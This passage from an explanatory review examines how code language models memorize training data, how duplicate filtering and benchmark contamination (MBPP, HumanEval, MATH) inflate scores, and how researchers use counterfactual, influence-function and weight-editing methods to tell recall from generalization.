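The repeated Java passages in StarCoder2's original training data survived near-duplicate filtering because such filters compare whole files. Suppose two files, each with 300 different lines, share only a 60-line function for parsing dates. The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of items two files share by the number that appear in either. Counted in lines, that is 60/540, or 0.11. Allamanis's tool, which compares names and constants instead of lines, requires scores of 0.8 and 0.7 on two versions of this index to treat files as duplicates. A filter with thresholds like these would keep both files, and if a thousand such files contained the function, it would keep all thousand copies.

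In web text, too, Kandpal and colleagues found millions of 400-character sequences with at least ten copies in collections whose developers had already removed duplicate documents.

Searching for repeated passages, as Lee and colleagues did, would find the date function. But deleting it from the middle of a program may leave code that no longer runs, which is a poor training example. An exact search also misses copies whose edits leave no run of 50 identical tokens. When Carlini and colleagues tested the C4 models, removing repeated passages reduced the share that the model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help for passages with more than 100 copies, probably because the search had missed many near-copies.

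### Duplicates shared by training and test sets

In 2018, Allamanis measured how much duplicates shared by the training and test sets inflate accuracy, using a simple neural network that predicted the next token of JavaScript files. He split the files at random, as researchers commonly did, which would leave about 24% of the test files with a near-duplicate in the training set. The model's accuracy was 55.1% on a test set that included such files and 49.1% without them. Excluding them lowered its accuracy on identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables and functions, from 17.7% to 8.6%.

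The size of the effect depended on the task. One system's score for guessing variable names fell from 55.0% to 34.4%, while another's accuracy at predicting the type of the next code element fell only from 75.7% to 71.8%. Performance fell most on names and text strings because they are hard to predict from general patterns, so a memorized copy helps more.

When Allamanis gave the JavaScript network more capacity, the gap between the two scores widened. A comparison on a test with duplicates can therefore favor a larger model because it memorizes more, not because it handles new code better. Assigning whole projects to either the training or the test set removes only some of the duplication. In one large Java collection, it reduced the share of test files with a duplicate in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the exact drops in score don't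 carry over, but anyone who tests a code model on public code faces the same problem.

### How size acts over training

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) followed models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters through training. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it as the most likely next token, given the real text before it. This is a much weaker requirement than reproducing 50 tokens in a row. Larger models needed fewer passes through a collection of about 103 million tokens to memorize 90% of it, even when the researchers held the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) constant.

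To measure forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of unseen text, then returned to the ordinary training data. The share of the batch that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then leveled off, at a higher level for larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less. But the batch resembled the rest of the data, and a larger model would predict more of it correctly even without training on it. Their figure does not subtract these correct predictions, so some of the apparent memory may be generalization.

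*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on random binary sequences, which contain no pattern to generalize from. Larger models still memorized faster, and how much they could memorize depended mainly on their number of parameters.

Memorization may approach a limit in larger models, but the evidence is weak. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the number of fully memorized sequences grew more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion, and interprets this as a sign of limited capacity. But the first range is a 40-fold increase in size and the second only about fourfold, so a log-linear relation would itself give about two and a half times as much growth in the first.

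Developers would like to know before an expensive training run which passages the finished model will memorize. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether cheaper models could predict this. It used the Pythia family and measured memorization of 32-token passages after 32-token prompts. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but these made up only 19.7% of everything the larger model had memorized. Even the passages memorized by the 6.9-billion-parameter model included only 79.5% of those memorized by the 12-billion-parameter model.

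Partly trained versions of the large model had the same weakness. About a sixth of the way through training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized half of the early passages it would have memorized by the end, and it reached 91.6% only after about 86% of training. If a small or unfinished model reproduces a passage, the final model probably will too, but a failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the final model will also fail.

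By the same figures, the 12-billion-parameter model memorized about 4.9 times as many passages as the smallest one (0.956/0.197), although it is 171 times as large.

### Do smaller code models memorize more when fine-tuned?

Salerno and colleagues report an apparent exception to the effect of size. They conclude that fine-tuning data is easier to extract from smaller models, based on passages with more than three copies, where fine-tuning added 36.8 points for the smallest StarCoder2 and 30.9 for the largest.

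In the other rows of the table, however, which cover passages with one, two or three copies, the largest model both completed the most and gained the most. Even on the most duplicated passages, the largest model had gained more than the smallest after one pass through the fine-tuning data (24.9 points against 19.6), and the order reversed only on the second pass.

The largest model may have improved less because it had less room to improve. Before fine-tuning, it could already complete 30.0% of the most duplicated passages, compared with 26.3% for the smallest. This explains only part of the difference, because as a share of the passages each model could not complete beforehand, the gain was still about 50% for the smallest model and 44% for the largest.

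But the exception disappears with 250-token prompts. The largest model completed 88.8% of the most duplicated passages and the smallest 81.5%. As a share of the passages each model could not complete before fine-tuning, the gains were about 81% and 73%. The largest model had apparently memorized at least as much as the smallest but needed more context to reproduce it. All three sizes also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The experiment shows that the ranking of model sizes can change with the prompt and the number of copies, but it is not good evidence that small code models memorize more.

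### Reinforcement learning on code completion

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) examines models that learn from human preferences. To train such a model, developers fine-tune a model on code, train a separate reward model to score completions as people would, and then use reinforcement learning to make the first model produce completions that score well.

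The study used 6,554 synthetic Python examples and a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model. An example counted as memorized if the model's completion was within a small edit distance of the original and closer to it than the completion of a control model that had not trained on the examples. Fine-tuned directly on the examples, the model memorized 17.6% of those used to test for copied code. When the examples were used to train the reward model instead, the final code model memorized 0.9%. It also memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them.

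The likely reason is that a reward carries very little information. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward each token of the original, while reinforcement learning only scores code the model wrote itself. Methods that train directly on preferred answers, without a separate reward model, lack this protection. With one such method, two Gemma models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the examples.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what a model has memorized. Of 319 examples that a model had memorized during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorized after reinforcement learning. In another test, the fine-tuned model reproduced planted file paths in 54.8% of completions. Reinforcement learning left this rate unchanged when a strong penalty kept the model close to its earlier behavior, but reduced it to 12.6% when the penalty was weak.

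These experiments did not cover training that rewards a model for passing unit tests, which many current code models receive. A test result contains none of the solution's text, so this training should be a poor way to make a model memorize a new solution. But if the model already recalls a solution that passes, the reward makes it more likely to produce that solution again.

### More recall need not mean a larger share

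Larger models can reproduce more of their training data, but recall does not necessarily account for a larger share of what they can do. Suppose a small model solves 20 of 100 programming tasks, 10 of them by recall, and a larger one solves 80, 20 of them by recall. The larger model solves twice as many tasks by recall, but recall accounts for only a quarter of its solutions, compared with half for the small model. The extraction studies measure only the amount of recall, not how many tasks a model solves by generalization, and a passage that a model can complete from a 450-token prompt may never help it solve anything.

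As models get larger, the share of their behavior that is recall could rise or fall. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorized more of their training data before their predictions on unseen text began to get worse, so more memorization did not have to harm generalization. But the larger CodeParrot model copied noticeably more than the smaller one and solved hardly any more problems. On the JavaScript test with duplicates, extra capacity increased the part of the score that came from recall.

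## Whether a particular training example caused the output

To find out whether a training example caused an output, researchers need to know what the model would have written if it had never trained on that example.

### Comparing models with and without an example

A model has counterfactually memorized an example if it reproduces the example and a reference model does not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turned this idea into a score for language models. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it, the score of an example x is:

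mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Each average covers many models trained on different random subsets of the data, which reduces the effect of chance in any one training run. If models trained with the file containing `parcel_fee` predict 95% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 60%, the file's score is 0.35. For a file containing only a common license, both groups might reach 99%, which gives a score of zero. The subtraction removes whatever any competent model would produce. Pappu and colleagues give the example of a completion that only has to close a parenthesis.

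The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the original experiments, which used 400 models, the counterfactually memorized texts were generally unconventional, such as passages in capital letters, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text.

However, a score of zero does not show that a model generalized. If ten thousand files contain the same license, leaving one out changes almost nothing, so every copy scores close to zero even though the model is reciting the license. Deleting every copy of a passage does not always stop a model from completing it, either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* deleted every stretch of training data that shared a short run of tokens with certain passages, then trained a model from scratch. The model could still complete some of those passages.

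### Functions that behave like the training code

Because training hundreds of large models for one experiment would cost far too much, Meeus and colleagues used open models whose developers had released versions from before and after a late stage of training. They used the earlier version as the reference model, and the later one had trained on the code in question. That code was in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go for OLMo 3 (7 or 32 billion parameters), and only in Python for StarCoder (15 billion) and CrystalCoder (7 billion).

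The researchers selected functions with meaningful logic by filtering for rules an owner would expect to stay confidential, such as pricing rules. Only 7% to 10% of functions passed. Both versions of each model then continued each function by greedy decoding, given its signature and the code before it but not the written description.

A coding agent ran the original function and both continuations on about ten inputs to compare their behavior. Real code is hard to run in isolation because it may call a database or depend on the rest of a project, so the agent built stand-ins for whatever was missing. It recorded what each function returned, along with any errors, printed text, changed objects and calls to other software. The agent obtained a conclusive result for about 90% of functions. On one set of Python functions, the best procedure without an agent produced a conclusive result for only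 12.8%.

The similarity between an original function x and a generated function y is:

similarity(x, y) = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

Here Exec(x, Iₖ) is everything observable when x runs on input k. The bracketed term is 1 if the two functions behave identically on that input and 0 otherwise, so the similarity is the share of the N inputs on which they match. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorized if the later version's continuation scored at least 0.8 on this similarity but below 0.75 on BLEU, and the earlier version's continuation scored below 0.8 on the similarity.

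For the function with fixed values for particular cities, the whole prompt was one line:

```python
def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:
```

The training function holds a table of rates for three Bulgarian cities and loops over sales thresholds to find the right one. In Varna, the rate is 4.5% for sales up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000 and 13% above that. The later version of OLMo 3 32B wrote a chain of `if` and `elif` conditions instead, with the same three cities, the same thresholds and the same rates for Varna. Its BLEU score was only 0.26, and its 80% match in behavior just met the cutoff. For an unknown city, for example, the original raises an error, while the model's code returns zero. The earlier version made up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. The later version could not have worked out Varna's rates through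 better programming skill, so it almost certainly learned them during the extra training.

| Model | Languages tested | Functions functionally memorized |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B | Python | 0.3–0.5% |

Rates were 20% to 70% higher for the larger OLMo model than for the smaller one, which is consistent with extraction studies that found memorization grows with model size. These rates are in addition to the 0.3% to 1.0% of functions that only the later versions copied near-verbatim.

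Running the code took the agent two to five minutes per function, so the researchers looked for a faster test. The best was asking a language model whether two functions encode the same logic. This caught 68% of functional matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. About 2% of the functions in that test were matches, so roughly four in ten of the flagged functions would be false alarms.

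### Weaknesses of the comparison

The reference models are only approximate. OLMo 3 had already trained on Stack-Edu, one of the two code collections, before the late stage began, so its earlier version may have memorized some of the functions. That would make the rates too low. The late stage also included other data that could make the model a better programmer, which would make the rates too high.

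The second objection applies to some of the published examples. One is a Go function that limits how many requests a user can send. It uses a standard method, adding to a capped allowance as time passes and subtracting one for each request, that a better programmer might write from the names in the prompt. Another, in C, identifies a credit card's brand from its leading digits, and the digits each brand uses are public. Both passed the filter for confidential logic, so passing it does not guarantee that only the training function could have supplied the answer.

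Some of the published results for C also appear to have changed by chance. The earlier version of OLMo 3 32B matched the behavior of 6.3% of the C functions, and another 3.4% counted as newly memorized. If the later version had kept every earlier match, it would have matched at least 9.7%. It matched 8.1%, so at least 1.6% of the functions were matched by the earlier version but not the later one. Some of the 3.4% may likewise be chance gains unrelated to the training code. Repeating the comparison on functions that neither version had trained on would show how common such changes are.

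Even when the late stage clearly caused a match, the comparison cannot show that one particular function was responsible. Meeus and colleagues searched the late-stage data for semantic duplicates, items that do the same task in different code. Python functions that the later model matched only in behavior had an average of 83 duplicates each, compared with 14 for functions that it did not reproduce. Three of the closest duplicates of the commission function had very similar logic but were structured differently. The model may have learned the rule from many versions of it.

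The rates also apply only to functions that passed the filter. Typical code is more predictable, so a model would match more of it without having been trained on it. The share of typical code that a model memorizes could be higher or lower than the share of filtered functions.

### Estimating the influence of single documents

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one document were missing from the training data, without the cost of training the model again. The estimate relies on gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase some quantity. The influence of a document x on an output is:

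influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, f for the log-probability that the model gives the output, and L(x, θ) for the model's loss on document x, which measures how badly the model predicts x. Training on x moves the parameters in the direction −∇L, and ∇f is the direction that makes the output more likely, so the score is high when the document pushed the model toward the output. The matrix H describes how the loss on the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that hardly affect that loss. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

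*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare how models answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The study covered two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 80 questions per model. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half asked for the result of two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

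For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero. The answers could have been missing from the sample, so the researchers searched for them. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500, so the model had trained on those steps but the method ranked them as less influential. This check is much weaker for slopes and equations, where the search found only three such steps.

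The documents that most influenced answers to mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others similarly, even though the numbers differed. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Seven of these documents did the calculation in code. Material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data, and other code was about twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so it had a strong effect but did not always help.

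These results are good evidence that the models applied a learned method to new numbers, which is generalization, but they do not carry over directly to programming. One of the influential documents was a JavaScript function that calculates a line's slope. A model answering a mathematical question can use the method in that function, but a code model asked to write a slope function could reproduce the function itself as the solution, which would be recall.

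Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens of training data, so more influential documents may lie outside their sample. They also chose types of problem that the models usually got right, and none of the tasks involved writing a program.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to programming tasks. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of mathematical and programming examples, then traced its correct answers on MBPP, a programming benchmark, back to those examples. Python examples had the most influence on average, but mathematical ones contributed too, especially those in formal notation. In a second experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, easy programming examples and hard mathematical ones helped most with code. Changing the mixture accordingly raised the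 model's pass rate on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, from 33.8% to 35.3%.

That gain amounts to about six problems out of 400, so it only weakly confirms the influence scores. The finding that mathematics helps with code suggests some generalization, because a mathematical example is unlikely to contain the solution to a programming task. But Kou and colleagues traced only fine-tuning examples, so the models may have already seen solutions to the test problems in the much larger body of code from earlier training.

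### How reliable the estimates are

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining. They trained two small models, one with and one without every training sentence that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, the removed sentences were the likely cause, and a reliable influence function should rank them highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. How often they did varied with the type of property, the size of the model and the approximation method.

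The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models rarely train for that long. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that estimating the effect of one document at a time can also miss the effect of a group. In code, if 80 training functions encode the same rule, removing any one may change very little, and a solution the model recalls could appear to draw weakly on many sources. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data.

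Ruis and colleagues validated their method on a smaller scale. When they removed the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and trained it again, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The difference they found between facts and mathematics is also too large to dismiss as noise. But for 45% to 70% of the factual questions, none of the 500 top-ranked documents contained the answer, so a model may have recalled an answer even when it doesn't appear in the top-ranked documents.

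### Removing memorized text from a model's weights

If recall and generalization used different parts of a model, researchers could remove one and see what remained. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this with OLMo 2 7B, an open general-purpose model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the model's weights change in a given direction. A single memorized passage tends to depend on a few sharply curved directions, but these differ between passages, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that many inputs share remain curved.

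The researchers estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. In three of the model's later layers, they kept the most curved components, which accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. When given the text that preceded each passage, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized passages before the edit and 3.4% afterward. On a set of historical quotations that the researchers had not used to choose their settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

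| Ability | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit left logical reasoning almost intact, so reasoning does not seem to depend on the components the model needs for recitation. The loss in mathematics is harder to interpret. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic facts, or that exact calculation may need specialized components that few other tasks use. In the second case, the edit would have removed some real skill along with the memorized text. They also warn that the deleted passages may return after further training.

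No test measured whether the edited model could still write code. The nearest result comes from the computer science questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where the score barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. This is weak evidence about programming, which requires exact names and argument orders as well as reasoning. Among factual questions, the edit did the most damage to rare facts. Accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact changed by only a few points. If code follows the same pattern, an edited model would still use `math.ceil` correctly but would start to confuse the arguments of functions in obscure libraries, and its programs would fail even where its reasoning was sound.

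## What happens when models train on test questions or close equivalents

A benchmark's questions and reference answers are usually public, so researchers can search training data for them and check whether models do better on the ones that appear there. They can also add test questions to a model's training data and measure how much its score rises.

### Searching training data for known solutions

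In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP in the GitHub portion of the Pile and the Python portion of The Stack. They slid a window along each file one character at a time and scored every stretch by how few edits would turn it into the solution. They then rescored the 500 closest stretches with Dolos, a code plagiarism detector that ignores names and spacing. They kept the higher of each stretch's two scores and counted a problem as seen if any stretch scored a perfect 100.

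By this standard, The Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval problems and 20.8% of MBPP problems, even after a text filter meant to remove both benchmarks. The Pile contained solutions to 12.2% and 3.6%, respectively.

StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems it had seen in training and 33.8% of the others. Problems with common solutions might be easier, so Riddell and colleagues checked how CodeGen-NL-16B, a model trained on the Pile, did on the same 104. It solved only 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole. The problems were apparently harder than average for a model that had not seen them, so exposure better explains StarCoderBase's advantage. If StarCoderBase had solved them at the same rate as the rest, its MBPP score would have been 33.8% instead of 41.6%.

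The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems found in the Pile were also in The Stack. The higher scores on seen HumanEval problems could therefore come from exposure, easier problems, or both.

Exposure can also distort comparisons between models. StarCoderBase led Pythia-12B by 23.8 points on MBPP, but by only 13.9 after Riddell and colleagues removed the problems that had similar solutions in each model's training data.

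The search looked for only one reference solution per problem, so it missed correct solutions that work differently. It also wrongly gave a perfect score to a function that counts numbers at or below zero, when the task was to count positive ones.

A model can fail a task even when its training data contains a genuine match for the solution. One MBPP task asks for "the closest smaller number than n", and its reference solution returns n − 1. StarCoderBase got this task wrong, although similar code appeared at least ten times in its training data. Nothing in a line that subtracts one suggests the task's description, so the model may never have learned to connect the two.

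Benchmarks enter training data easily. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They add that benchmarks can also leak indirectly, because many developers train on synthetic data (problems and solutions that another model wrote), and some of these problems closely resemble benchmark questions.

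### The same task in different words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems, including reworded questions, in the training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of the data used to turn the base model into an assistant, plus a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. The search had three steps:

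1. An embedding model turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each benchmark problem, the researchers took training items from the most similar 0.1%, either the closest 100 or a random 100.
3. A language model judged whether each item was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it accepted.

One match was for an MBPP task that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. These are the main loops of the two solutions:

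```python
# MBPP reference solution
while stack:
    c_num = stack.pop()
    next = c_num.pop()
    # ...
    if isinstance(next, list):
        if next: stack.append(list(next))
    else: result_list.append(next)

# Training example
for element in nested_list:
    if isinstance(element, list):
        flattened_list.extend(flatten_nested_list(element))
    else:
        flattened_list.append(element)
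```

The reference solution and the training example perform the same task but share very little text. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes items from the end of each, then reverses the result. The training example works from the front and calls itself on every inner list.

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same task, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. When the training item was a more general task that included the test problem, the judge missed 30.4% of CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of MBPP pairs.

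The researchers call their figures lower bounds because of the misses. But a problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any one of its 100 matches, so false alarms also accumulate. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs, and at that rate a problem with 100 unrelated matches would have a 99% chance of at least one false duplicate. The second model's recheck lowers this risk by an unknown amount. The closest match alone gives better evidence, and it was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems. This supports widespread duplication of MBPP, though not the exact figure of 100%. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, so the 75.9% figure depends much more on the judge's accuracy, though the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labeled set.

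### Why filters miss these duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the duplicates they had found through the text-matching filters that developers had published for several models, along with some standard alternatives. The most effective filter, which OpenAI described for GPT-4, looks for a shared string of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

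Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed some of the duplicates that a text filter catches easily. The test therefore makes such filters look a little less effective than they are. The results show how much gets past them, not the share of all duplicates that they catch.

A filter loose enough to catch rewritten duplicates would also delete a lot of unrelated code. Matton and colleagues give the example of two instructions, one to check whether a string is a float and the other to check whether it is a verb. They differ by one word but need completely different programs.

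### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how training on duplicates affects a model's score by splitting MBPP into two halves of about 210 problems each. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original problems from both. They used HumanEval as a control because it also tests short Python functions but its problems were not in the fine-tuning data.

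Some models trained on exact copies of MBPP problems and others on semantic duplicates. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the semantic duplicates by rewording each question five ways and writing five alternative solutions. A third training set contained text that resembled MBPP problems but did not duplicate them.

| Fine-tuning data | Seen half of MBPP | Held-out half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
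| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The original model scored 46.4%. Training on exact copies added 16.6 points on seen problems but only 2.4 on held-out ones, as one would expect if the model mostly memorized the answers. Training on semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on seen problems and 7.2 on held-out ones, so most of the benefit did not depend on training on the particular problem.

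Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The gain of almost 17 points is much too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain part of the 7-point gain on held-out problems. The held-out problems were also not entirely new to the model, because Olmo 3's original training data contained semantic duplicates of problems in both halves.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for shallow generalization, meaning gains that reach unseen problems from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. They did not find it on MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP, possibly because the duplicates were good training data. A much stronger model had written several solutions to each problem, commented every line, and checked the solutions against tests.

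The evidence for shallow generalization in this experiment comes from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark made of murder mysteries. Training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves but didn't change accuracy on a related detective benchmark. However, Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on the detective benchmark before this training (28% against 24% for guessing), so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement.

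### How much a natural amount of duplication adds

The researchers also estimated how often semantic duplicates occur naturally. For each MBPP problem, they sampled matches from the most similar 0.1% of training items, and the judge accepted about 40% of them as duplicates. This implies that each problem has roughly 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples (40% of 0.1%).

The researchers then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, which included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than models fine-tuned without duplicates.

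This gain at a "natural" rate is weak evidence about code. The rate comes from MBPP, but the test used MuSR, for which the researchers found no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also meant that 5% of the training data was about murder mysteries. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

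### Inflated scores or ordinary learning?

If training on problems like those in a benchmark raises a model's score on benchmark problems it has not seen, it is debatable whether the score is inflated. The argument that it is inflated rests on how people use benchmarks. They treat an MBPP score as evidence of how well a model programs in Python in general, which is misleading if the gain doesn't extend to problems outside MBPP.

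When Matton and colleagues added a popular synthetic dataset to the fine-tuning of Command R, Cohere's language model, the model's score rose by 9 points on HumanEval and 2 points on MBPP. Its score did not change on Less Basic Python Problems, a set of 161 problems the researchers wrote to avoid overlap with existing data. These problems are harder, but the refreshed Command R solved 35% of them, so there was room for improvement.

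Learning to solve a kind of problem from examples is what training is for. A model that solves a held-out problem with a method it learned from other problems has generalized, even if not very far. If training covers most of the tasks users bring, the model will be useful even if it can't handle unfamiliar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection against their own work and largely accept it. They describe benchmark gains as real but partly shallow, and reply that developers should acknowledge that test questions resemble training data and that covering many familiar tasks may not be equivalent to coping with new ones.

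Their broad definition of a semantic duplicate also weakens the case that scores are inflated. About 43% of the MBPP duplicates they classified, and 63% of the CodeForces ones, are different problems that the same algorithm solves. In one pair, the MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training example is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The method for the training example also solves the MBPP task if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the model still has to find that substitution. Most programmers would call this applying a known technique, so the share of problems with duplicates is much higher than the share a model could solve by recall.

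Whether a gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is used to predict. Practice on short Python exercises is a legitimate way for a model to get better at them, and a higher MBPP score would correctly predict better performance on such exercises. The score would be a poor basis for predicting how the model handles an unfamiliar codebase.

### How the number of copies matters

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition math problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without having seen them in training.

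With ten or fewer copies of the test problems in the training data, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to nearly the maximum. The gain was pure recall, because scores collapsed on versions of the problems with new wording or different numbers.

A single copy did not help the models produce correct answers, but it made most of them better at predicting the reference solutions than a fitted trend suggests they could become with unlimited training on clean data. That trend is extrapolated a long way from a few small models, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

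Reciting a long solution is difficult because one wrong token can throw the model off course. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with the model's loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the memorized continuation:

L(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

P(T) = exp(−[L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)])

Here L(t) is the loss at token t, and P(T) is the chance of reproducing all T tokens of a solution when the model samples from its own probabilities. As the model gets further into a memorized text, the loss usually falls toward a floor E at a rate set by α.

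If the floor E is above zero, the chance of finishing shrinks exponentially with length. With E = 0.01, a model would complete a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time (e^−4). If the floor is about zero, the chance still falls toward zero when α is at most 1, but more slowly. When α is greater than 1, the model's uncertainty falls so quickly that the chance of finishing levels off above zero, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

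Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, can move a model from one of these cases to another. Raising it from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1 reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

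Raising the temperature would probably be a weaker test of recall in code. HumanEval and MBPP solutions are short, so a model has fewer chances to go wrong. A competent code model that departs from a memorized solution can often still pass the tests by finishing the program another way, while these small models had no mathematical skill to fall back on.

### Estimating the effect of exposure on code tasks

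*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tests exposure with tasks that no model can solve through skill alone. Each task describes a SQL query or Python function with one value missing and offers four candidate values. An invented registry links a key in the task to the correct value. Like the 340 and 55 in `parcel_fee`, this value can't be worked out from the description, so a model that hasn't trained on the registry entry can only guess.

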